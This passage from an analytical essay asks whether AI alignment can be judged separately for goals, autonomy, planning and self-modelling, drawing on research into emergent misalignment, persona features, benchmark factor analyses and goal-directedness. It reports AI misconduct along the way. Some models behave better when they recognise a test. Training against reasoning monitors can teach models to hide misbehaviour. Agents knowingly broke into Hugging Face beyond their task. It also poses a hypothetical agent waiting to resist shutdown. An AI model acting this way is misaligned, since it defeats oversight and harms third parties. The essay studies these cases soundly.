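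The results aren't completely clean, because speakers sometimes use "not" to reject a presupposition, as in "The knave didn't steal the tarts: there is no knave." A developer could similarly say, "The agent isn't aligned about its own shutdown: it has no notion of shutdown." It is much harder to call the agent *misaligned* about its shutdown for that reason, unless the complaint is that it ought to have such a notion. A form that offers only "aligned" and "not aligned" will therefore group the invoice agent with an agent that resists being shut down.

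The tests also depend on what people mean by "aligned". An engineer who uses "aligned about shutdown" to mean "stops when told" won't hear any presupposition about a self-model, but a customer might, without noticing. If someone mentions meeting Fred's sister, people who didn't know Fred had a sister usually just accept that he does. Linguists call this accommodation. Similarly, a director who hears that her agent is aligned about its own shutdown may believe that it understands and accepts shutdown. The conditional claim "If it has any notion of shutdown, it is aligned about it" wouldn't mislead her this way, just as "If numbers have colours, the number two is green" is less odd than "The number two is green". The developer would still need evidence for the conditional claim.

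### Absent, indefinite or unmeasured

An evaluator might leave an entry blank for three reasons. The system may lack the capacity, as the invoice agent does with shutdown, it may have the capacity but nothing definite to judge, or the evaluator may not have managed to find out. The verdict lapses only in the first two cases.

An AI agent might run a hotel's staffing and supplies. Its aims for today, clean rooms and enough people to serve breakfast, are steady. It can also produce a detailed plan for the autumn whenever the owner asks, but the plan is built around cutting wages on Monday, training the waiters on Tuesday, and saving for a boiler on Wednesday. Nothing has happened to justify the changes, and the agent's daily work serves none of these plans. The agent can plan, so the verdict lapses for a different reason than the invoice agent's did. This agent has no autumn aims for the owner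 to compare with her own, so the verdict on its planning applies to today but lapses for the autumn.

If she wants an agent to settle on a plan and keep to it, one that changes its mind every day fails that standard, and she might call it misaligned for that reason. But she can't say that it is working towards the wrong outcome for the autumn, because it isn't working towards any. If it pursued wage cuts every day, even feebly, it would have a weak aim that she could object to. How often real systems lose their aims over long tasks is an empirical question.

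The owner may not have decided what she wants from the autumn either. Then there is no target for any agent to be aligned or misaligned with. This problem has nothing to do with the agent's profile, and she can fix it by deciding what she wants.

An unmeasured entry is different because the system has a definite disposition that nobody has found, and that may be very hard to find. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a result by Agarwal about checking whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input. For one simple kind of neural network, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. For architectures that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable, which means that no single method gives the right answer for every system. These are worst-case results, and particular systems may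 be easy to check. Even when the problem is undecidable, each system either has the property or lacks it, so a verdict could remain unmeasured forever without lapsing.

Mistaking an unmeasured disposition for an absent one is dangerous. Großmann also cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models given extra training on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a model that knows about tests can look safer than it is. A model that recognised a shutdown test might likewise behave as if it had no notion of shutdown.

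The director could run a small test. In some sessions she tells the invoice agent that she will end the session at six with payments still pending, and in others she doesn't mention it. If the agent handles the payments the same way with or without the warning, however she phrases it, she has some evidence that it takes no account of shutdown. If its reaction varies for no apparent reason, its attitude may be indefinite. If it reliably hurries to finish, or reliably leaves a note for the next session, it has a disposition that she can judge. A clever enough agent could hide its reaction, so a finding of "no verdict" can be mistaken.

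### Can conduct always settle the matter?

Someone who defines alignment by behaviour may think a verdict never lapses. When the director ends the invoice agent's session, she can compare whatever it does with what she wanted. She wanted it to stop and it stopped, so on this view it is aligned.

The crudest version of this view judges systems by their results. Großmann argues that results alone can't show that a system is misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm unintended, and "misaligned" comes to mean little more than "it went badly". Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that this suited what people wanted and knew at the time. If transformers later did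 severe harm to society, judging by results would make that system misaligned in retrospect. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by considering what someone could have known when she acted. Großmann concludes that people should set the target in advance.

A careful behaviourist can agree with this and still fix the target first, then judge the system's behaviour regardless of its results. Großmann notes that recent working definitions already count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even when it does no harm. The argument about results therefore doesn't refute her view, although it shows that a good record isn't enough.

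The director's difficulty is that the same conduct can have very different explanations. Suppose three agents stop promptly at six every evening. The first has no notion of shutdown, the second understands shutdown and accepts it, and the third understands it but is waiting for a day when resistance would work. The behaviourist can reply that the agents would act differently from one another in other circumstances, such as when they could copy themselves to another server. The reply is a good one for the two agents that understand shutdown. But the first agent won't recognise a chance to escape unless somebody gives it the notion of shutdown, and the director would then be judging a changed agent. She can describe what the unchanged agent does when a session ends, but she can't describe that behaviour as accepting or resisting shutdown.

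The behaviourist can still say that the agent stops when told. This verdict is true and useful, and it never lapses because it presupposes so little that it applies equally well to a lawnmower. A report shouldn't list it as "aligned on self-modelling".

Investigators of real incidents also look beyond outward conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident". Großmann recounts that the agents recognised the attack was unintended and carried on. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. An automated security scanner with the wrong address might have hit the same servers without recognising anything. Someone with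 only the victim's traffic logs could tell there had been an intrusion, but not whether an agent had knowingly gone beyond its task. What an agent writes is imperfect evidence too. Großmann cites work showing that training a model against monitors of its written reasoning may teach it to conceal its misbehaviour.

### Safe is not the same as aligned

Others accept that the invoice agent has no notion of shutdown and say that this is why it is aligned on that point. They argue that it will never set out to resist shutdown because it can't, and that the director wanted nothing more. We can call this the trivial view.

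One argument for letting a verdict lapse uses the same logic that made the chat model perfectly aligned on Baum's definition. If the agent never knew that somebody was about to shut it down, then "Every time it knew, it complied" and "Every time it knew, it resisted" are both true. If the first were evidence of alignment, the second would be evidence of misalignment. In ordinary speech, "every" usually presupposes that there are some cases, so a clerk who says he has written to every headmaster in Rochdale misleads his employer if the town has none.

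A defender of the trivial view could count the agent as aligned by defining a system as misaligned if it has knowingly resisted at least once, and aligned otherwise. But one could just as easily say that a system is aligned only if it has knowingly complied at least once, and then the agent would not be aligned. The agent's conduct gives no reason to prefer one definition over the other.

The trivial view is right that the agent is safe in this respect. In the ordinary sense of "safe", which is broader than Baum's, a system is safe in some respect if it is unlikely to cause the harm in question, for whatever reason, but it is aligned in that respect only if what it aims at or knowingly does matches the target.

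*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions people with locked-in syndrome, who on its account can't act on the world at all, however intelligent they are. Suppose one such man hates his brother and would poison him if he could. His brother is safe only because the man can't act. If the man recovered the use of his hands, his brother would be in danger, although the man's attitude hadn't changed. A system can also be aligned but unsafe. If the person who receives Christiano's apples turns out to be allergic to them, the assistant has done something dangerous while trying to do what she wants.

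The director can therefore record that her agent is safe with respect to deliberately resisting shutdown, without giving a verdict on whether it is aligned about shutdown. She should reassess its safety if the firm gives it control over its own server, even if it has learned nothing new. If the agent starts to take account of being shut down, she has to ask for the first time whether it is aligned about this.

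### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to make an AI system safe by leaving out parts of agency. They divide agency into three "pillars": *affordances* (the actions open to a system), *goal-directedness* (its tendency to prefer some outcomes and pursue them), and *intelligence* (its knowledge and ability to reason). They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is designed to have intelligence without goal-directedness. They also severely restrict its affordances, because agency comes in degrees and a single safeguard might fail.

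Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories of what causes what, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities that approximate the weighted average of the theories' predictions. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that a drug is harmful, the system should report a middling risk. The system only answers questions in this way and keeps no memory between them, so it has nowhere to store a continuing goal or a record of its own situation.

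Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, so removing its goals means removing those preferences. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. A language model trained only to match human text has no preference either, though developers usually add goals later through further training.

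If the design works, Scientist AI has no goals, takes no initiative, makes no long-term plans of its own and has no awareness of its situation, though it could still answer questions about any of these things. Its level of agency is what its designers want, but a verdict on its goals or its use of autonomy lapses because there is nothing to judge. Bengio and colleagues describe the design as "trustworthy and safe by design", and "safe" accurately describes what the system gains from lacking these features. Other verdicts still apply. For example, a standard of accuracy applies to any system that makes statements, and Scientist AI would fail it if it kept overstating the evidence that a drug works.

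In 2025, Scientist AI was a research plan, and researchers had tried its inference methods only on short theories in particular fields. Somebody would have to check that a finished system lacked the parts it was designed to lack. Bengio and colleagues themselves discuss several ways agency might return.

A theory in the world model might contain hidden instructions to pursue some goal. They think this is unlikely, partly because longer theories start with a lower probability. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory $2^{10}=1024$ times less probable before the system processes any data. The instructions would probably also make the theory's predictions worse. They still call for more research on this danger.

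Self-fulfilling forecasts are a harder case. Suppose a regulator asks Scientist AI whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and publishes the answer. "Almost certainly" might start the rush and "almost certainly not" might prevent it, so either answer would turn out to be correct. If the system picked one at random, it could ruin the bank without preferring any outcome, which would make it unsafe but not misaligned. If it reliably picked the answer that ruins banks, it would be favouring one outcome over another when both answers were equally accurate. On Bengio and colleagues' definition that looks like a goal, and a verdict of aligned or misaligned would apply to it. Their remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, so that the forecast can't affect what it predicts.

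A user could also make Scientist AI part of an agent. She could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have another program carry out the answer, include the results in her next question and repeat. The loop would have a goal, a memory and a way to act, even if the inference machine inside it is unchanged. If she used the loop to run a pharmacy, she would have to judge the loop's goals separately, because the blank entry for Scientist AI's goals does not cover them.

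## Whether the dimensions come apart in actual systems

A separate verdict for each dimension of agency is useful only if the verdicts can differ in systems that people actually build. Suppose the developer retrains the invoice agent so that it stops paying bills over £5,000 without asking. If it still pays the right suppliers and holds money back for the wages, its conduct has changed on autonomy but not on the other dimensions, which would support separate verdicts. The case for them would be weaker if one cause changed conduct on every dimension at once, for example if training an agent to overstep its limit also made it pay fraudsters and neglect the wages.

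Changing one thing in a system and measuring the rest gives better evidence than comparing many systems. A developer that takes care over honesty may take care over everything else, so its models do well on every test even if no one kind of good conduct affects another. A pair of systems is better evidence still if one goes wrong on dimension A but not B, and the other on B but not A. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. A single fault that varied only in severity couldn't produce it, because the dimension more sensitive to that fault would always go wrong first.

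Experiments can't settle the whole dispute. Dimensions that tend to go wrong together can still be judged separately, just as a doctor can report on each kidney although high blood pressure tends to damage both. And even if two dimensions vary independently, the acceptable level of one may depend on the other, as with horizon and permissions in the bakery. But if systems never went wrong on one dimension alone, a director would learn little more from separate verdicts than from an overall one.

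### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence that faults tend to occur together comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, often on a narrow set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it misaligned on tasks unrelated to coding. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

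Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole without mentioning it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the more recent GPT-4.1. When a user wrote that she had had enough of her husband, one fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman.

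Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the intent its training answers seem to express. Someone who secretly puts a vulnerability in another person's program probably doesn't mean them well, and a model that learns to act like such a person might also give bad advice on subjects unrelated to code.

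Training on one narrow task changed the models' conduct almost everywhere the researchers looked, which makes separate verdicts harder to defend. However, a change that spreads from coding to answers about marriage doesn't show that misalignment spreads from one dimension of agency to another. The eight questions mostly ask for a few sentences of text, and a model that only writes text has little chance to misuse its autonomy or plan badly for the long term. The fine-tuned models also did worse than the controls on a benchmark of text games that test ethical conduct, and they were more willing to deceive. These results are closer to the conduct that matters for agents, but they still don't measure each dimension separately.

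Betley and colleagues also describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model that recommends a hitman in one reply and praises Nazis in the next may have no aim that both replies serve. If so, its advice is misaligned by almost any standard, but it could be neither aligned nor misaligned in its goals, because it has none of the relevant kind. The experiments didn't search for hidden goals, though, so the description may only mean that nobody noticed one.

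A comparison in the same study comes close to a double dissociation. Some models had undergone "jailbreak" fine-tuning, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, and they complied without showing the broad misalignment of the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones. Such a model might refuse to help with a burglary but tell a bored user to try whatever is in the medicine cabinet. Neither fault is confined to a single dimension of agency, but because they can occur separately, they count against the idea that one underlying quantity, "how aligned the model is", determines everything a model does.

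### One cause inside the model?

If a single internal feature caused the spread, an overall verdict would have a physical basis, and verdicts on separate dimensions would mostly record that feature's effects. Several groups have looked for such a feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable pattern. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that try to give the assistant a new character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. A persona is a simulated character with a consistent set of traits, so turning one on could change many kinds of conduct together.

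Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They adjusted single features to see the effects, which is the kind of intervention needed to answer the question. Strengthening some features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

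Another approach compares a misaligned model's internal activity with that of the model it came from, and averages the difference to get a single direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, removing this direction at every layer of one model cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at only one layer cut them to 4%. The researchers who ran that experiment warned that one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complicated representation. Removing a single direction could suppress misaligned answers even if they have several separate causes.

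*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that misalignment is controlled by several switches rather than one. The researchers fine-tuned six models on narrowly harmful data, in twelve combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 ordinary user prompts that could be given a malicious answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, prompts close to the training data drew much worse answers than distant ones, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and what the paper calls "evilness". This pattern was almost absent in the unmodified models and absent in models that the researchers only told to be evil. The second result counts against the view that fine-tuning replaces the model's whole character with an evil one.

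The directions also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. Repairing one narrow fault can therefore make another worse, which would be hard to explain if both came from a single feature.

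The spread of misalignment also depends on superficial features. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but that this was largely an artefact of the length of the example answers. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could push the same model back and forth between misalignment and realignment. These findings make it unlikely that a narrow fault reliably spreads to everything else, though they don't make the original result false.

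A further test is whether anyone can keep such a fault narrow. Betley and colleagues tracked an open-weight coding model through its training and found no point where stopping early would have produced the coding habit without the broader misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules, hoping that one would produce a model with only the narrow fault. None worked well, though they describe the resulting misalignment as broad "yet uneven". Suppressing the relevant internal activity during training has worked better, and Betley and colleagues cite two studies in which it substantially reduced the spread. Telling the model that the insecure code is for a class also works, but in that case the user has asked for insecure code, so the model isn't at fault for writing it.

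The clearest example of the dimensions separating comes from an attempt to repair a fine-tuned model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then using two methods to steer its activations towards honesty.

| | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.3% | 0% |
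| After fine-tuning | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered towards honesty, method 1 | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered towards honesty, method 2 | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Steering raised the model's honesty score above its level before the model was damaged, but removed only about half of the misaligned answers. These results partly support both sides of the dispute. An intervention aimed at honesty also improved other conduct, so the two share some cause. But the model's other conduct remained far worse than the original's, and a single verdict on the whole model would hide the fact that its honesty had improved.

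### Do alignment tests share one factor?

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor, *g*. The statistical methods used to study *g* can also show whether models that score well on one alignment test tend to score well on others. Three studies from 2026 applied these methods to models, and each reached a different answer.

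Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, from sycophancy to long-term sabotage. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns, as when a user who claims expertise insists that a bad business plan is sound. Scores on nearly all the behaviours were positively correlated, and a single component accounted for 60.2% of the variance, against 7.8% for the next. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment has a general factor much like *g* in intelligence research, and suggest that training on one property may transfer to others.

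*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in eight existing safety benchmarks. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability along with the difficulty of each question. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%. These were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. The correlation between strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so the stricter models did worse on one benchmark.

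The third study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), audited agent benchmarks, which test what models do when they can take actions. Across 18 models, the main pattern in the scores mostly reflected general capability, and the study does not infer a shared safety factor.

| Study | Models in the analysis | Share of variance, first factor or component | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 60.2% | 1 |
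| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 47% | 3 |
| *Safety, or Just Capability?* | 18 | 40.8% (using ranks) | 0 |

The shares in the table differ less than the conclusions do. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark that penalises needless refusals, so a model couldn't do well on everything just by being cautious. Petrova and Burden had one AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, score every scenario. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample, but any bias it had toward certain models would raise all of their scores together and look like a general factor. Scoring may also have created the "contextual harm" factor in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, because the two benchmarks that define it are the only two of the eight that a program scores by matching strings of text.

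A larger worry is that the general factor may partly reflect capability. Petrova and Burden compared the factor with an index of capability for 19 of the models and found a correlation of 0.72, so capability could account for about 52% of the factor's variance. They point out that this leaves nearly half unexplained. But a capable model may pass a scenario because it recognises what the scenario is about, which would raise its score on all 37 behaviours without showing that the behaviours have a common source in the model's aims. Petrova and Burden also had fewer models than behaviours, and they accept that similar training across companies could produce the same pattern.

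Low correlations are also hard to interpret. Before concluding that honesty and refusal are separate, an evaluator needs some evidence that different tests of honesty agree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 56 benchmarks for this kind of agreement. Tests of the same capability tended to rank models consistently, but tests with the same safety label often didn't. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. The study suggests that many safety concepts may have several dimensions of their own. Alternatively, the tests may not measure what they are named after, in which case their disagreement would be weak evidence about alignment.

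None of the three factor analyses grouped its tests by dimension of agency, although some behaviours on Petrova and Burden's list correspond to a single dimension. For example, long-horizon sabotage relates to planning, and balancing autonomy with deference relates to autonomy. Most of these behaviours correlated with the general factor. The one exception was self-preservation, which mainly involves self-modelling.

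Self-preservation had a loading of −0.113 on the general factor, while the other 36 loadings were all positive. Petrova and Burden interpret this to mean that generally better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But on their published scale, where 5 is exemplary conduct and 1 is failure, a negative loading should mean the opposite, unless they scored this behaviour in reverse. The direction matters little, because a loading of that size accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the self-preservation scores, and 24 models are too few to distinguish it from zero. It is safer to conclude that a model's general score barely predicted its self-preservation score.

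A defender of separate verdicts would hope to find that, but the scoring can't detect when a model is neither aligned nor misaligned on a dimension. Every model gets a mark from 1 to 5 on every behaviour, so one with no notion of its own shutdown could earn the same 5 as one that understood shutdown and accepted it. Similar scores could then have quite different causes, which by itself would weaken their correlation with scores on other behaviours. An evaluator would first have to test what each model knows about its own situation.

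### Consistent errors and inconsistent ones

A system could aim at the right thing over a few steps and at nothing steady over a few hundred. The hotel agent, which made a new plan for the autumn every day, was an imagined case of this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something similar in actual models by splitting their errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

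$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose a baker wants 100 kilos of flour. One agent always orders 130, so it has a bias of 30 and no variance. Its error, the squared bias plus the variance, is 900. Another agent orders 70 half the time and 130 the other half, so its bias is zero and its variance is 900. The two agents have the same error, but only the first consistently orders too much. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance, $\text{variance}/\text{error}$, the *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. They used a related formula for multiple-choice questions, where the outcomes are probabilities.

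They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to things like being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Across all these tasks, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of the models' errors as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

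Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, they split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer answers were markedly less consistent, though about as accurate on average. A larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect, and in most cases slightly reduced the inconsistency. So the inconsistency seems to come from runs in which a model happens to reason for longer than it usually does on that question, rather than from long reasoning in general.

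Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as consistent or less so, and that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

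That last result is a fairly direct example of two dimensions differing within one system. A system's target belongs to its goal-directedness, and whether it keeps that target over many steps bears on its planning horizon. An evaluator could sensibly say that one of these models has the right target over ten steps but no steady target over a thousand, so there is nothing definite to judge as aligned or misaligned over the longer span.

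Most of the other tasks support this less well. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign of misalignment, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time may simply have a false belief about chemistry, which wouldn't make it misaligned on Christiano's or Carlsmith's definition. They could measure bias only on questions with known answers, so for open-ended questions about safety they measured only how much the answers varied. Error-incoherence is also the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so it can rise while consistent errors become rarer. If a model's errors fall from 100 to 10 while the inconsistent share rises from half to nine-tenths, its consistent errors fall from 50 to 1, though the remaining one may be the error that matters.

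The measure also can't identify goal drift, in which a system gradually moves away from its goal during a long task. An agent told to cut costs might drift towards speed on every run, which would show up as bias, or towards speed on one run and neatness on the next, which would show up as variance. Only in the first case has the agent acquired an aim that its owner could object to. To identify drift, the owner would need to look at how each run developed as well as where it finished. The frontier models in the study date from 2025, so its results don't show how long a task has to be before a current model starts to drift.

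### How hard a model tries

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated a model's goal-directedness from its ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed, while a strong one that doesn't bother isn't. In simplified form, their score is

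$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}.$$

The tasks involve stacking blocks in a simulated world. In one, a model must build the highest tower it can from two blocks, but its height measurements are noisy, so it should measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues tested the model on each part of the task separately to find out how well it could do. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm and the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm. If the model builds a tower of 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

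They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks, and most weren't fully goal-directed. All eight took more measurements when measuring was the whole task than when it was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks more than once, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

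The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on each task. The more goal-directed models also tended to persist in a different test, where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. But goal-directedness was distinct from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on that larger task but still scored close to full goal-directedness, even though the experimenters interrupted them with random actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

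So a model has something like a stable level of goal-directedness that its ability doesn't determine. The later study *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of aim. It finds that an agent is robust to changes that don't affect a task's difficulty, but sensitive to irrelevant cues that look like goals. Neither study measured autonomy, planning horizon and self-modelling in the same models, so neither shows that a developer could change one level without changing the others. Everitt and colleagues expect that more goal-directed models could form more autonomous agents, which suggests that goal-directedness and autonomy may rise together in practice.

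A low score does not amount to misalignment either. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be serving that aim faithfully. It has too little goal-directedness if the target is what the user asked for, but it may have the right amount if the target is what the developer trained it to do.

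### Autonomy and blame for a bank hack

The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions outside the scope of its task. This is a fault in how the model uses its autonomy. The finding alone doesn't show whether the model's goals were also at fault, because a system can exceed its instructions while trying to do what it thinks the user wants, as the invoice agent did.

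In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado instead varied an AI system's autonomy in a story. They gave people in Britain and the United States one of three versions, and in each version the system hacks bank accounts. With low autonomy, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. With medium autonomy, the user asks only for money and the system decides to hack. With high autonomy, the system also chooses to seek money, as a means to gain influence. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

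| AI's autonomy | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Once the AI chose the means, people held it more responsible than the user. Letting it choose the goal too made no significant difference, although that is a large step on most scales of autonomy. Someone might take these ratings as evidence that people already judge autonomy separately, or that they do so only up to a certain level of autonomy.

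However, the participants were judging cause and blame, and their ratings changed with factors that don't affect whether a system is aligned. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's rating as a cause in the medium version fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. When a human took the AI's place and made the same decision to hack, the average blame rose from 74 to 94. If alignment followed these ratings, a firm could change whether its system counted as aligned just by describing it as two components.

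The three versions differ not only in autonomy but also in what the user wants and what the AI is trying to achieve. In the low version, the user wants the hack, so the AI is doing what its user wants, even though the request is criminal. In the medium version, the AI picks a method the user never asked for, and in the high version it is pursuing power. Someone who judged only whether the AI's goals matched the user's could therefore reach different verdicts on the low and high versions without considering autonomy.

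## Whether separate verdicts add up to an overall one

At the end of the year, the finance director has to tell her board whether to keep the invoice agent. She has judged it aligned in its goals and planning, misaligned in its autonomy, and neither in its self-modelling, but the board wants one answer. If the separate verdicts settle an overall one, there must be a rule for combining them, and that rule must cover the dimension on which the agent is neither aligned nor misaligned.

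### Healthy in every respect, sick in one

Many ordinary adjectives raise the same problem. Whether a woman is healthy depends on her heart, her lungs, her joints and so on, and linguists call such adjectives multidimensional. Sassoon, in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, argues that they often come in pairs that follow opposite rules. By default, people call someone healthy only if she is healthy in every respect that matters in the context, but one illness is enough to make her sick. If $D$ is the set of relevant respects, then

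$$\text{healthy}(x)\iff \text{for every } d\in D,\ x \text{ is healthy in respect } d,$$

and "sick" is simply the negation of this.

The evidence comes from the word "except", which goes with general claims. "Everyone is happy except Dan" is fine, but "Someone is happy except Dan" isn't. In the same way, "healthy except for high blood pressure" sounds natural and "sick except for normal blood pressure" doesn't. Sassoon asked people to rate phrases like these for 18 pairs of adjectives. An adjective's score is positive if "except" suits the adjective better than its negation, after adjusting for how natural each sounds alone. "Healthy" scored 2.57 and "sick" −1.83. "Safe" and "dangerous", the pair closest in meaning to "aligned" and "misaligned", scored 1.11 and −2.73. The pattern has exceptions, such as "excellent", which is strongly positive but scored −1.38.

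Sassoon didn't test "aligned", but it seems to behave like "healthy". The director could naturally say "The agent is aligned except in its autonomy", but "The agent is misaligned except in its planning" sounds strained. If "aligned" follows this pattern, the director's agent is misaligned overall, because one misaligned dimension is enough.

That rule is strict, and it gets stricter the more finely the evaluator divides up agency. Suppose a system has an independent 90% chance of passing on each dimension. With four dimensions, its chance of passing on all of them is $0.9^4\approx0.66$. If the evaluator splits self-modelling into Ward's four abilities, there are seven dimensions, and the same system's chance falls to $0.9^7\approx0.48$.

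The rule also doesn't cover dimensions on which the agent is neither aligned nor misaligned. If the developer corrected the misalignment in the agent's autonomy, the agent would no longer be misaligned in any respect, but it still wouldn't be aligned in every respect, so neither "healthy" nor "sick" would describe it.

Willemsen, Reuter and Varga describe a related dispute in *What does it mean to be healthy?* Negativists think that health is merely the absence of disease, while positivists think it requires some positive state or ability. A man without an appendix can't get appendicitis, so a negativist should count him as healthy in that respect. A very strict positivist might require a working appendix. Most doctors would presumably disregard the missing appendix and assess the rest of his body. An evaluator could likewise count a lapsed verdict as a pass, count it as a fail, or leave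 it out of the overall verdict.

### Which agent is better aligned?

If the director is choosing between two agents, she may only need to know which is better aligned, not whether either is aligned outright. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* accounts for such comparisons with aggregation functions, which are rules that turn each thing's standing on each dimension into an overall ranking. Each adjective comes with one or more of these functions, and the context sets the standard a thing must reach to count as, say, athletic. A person can reach that standard without doing well on every dimension, as a slow runner with enormous endurance might.

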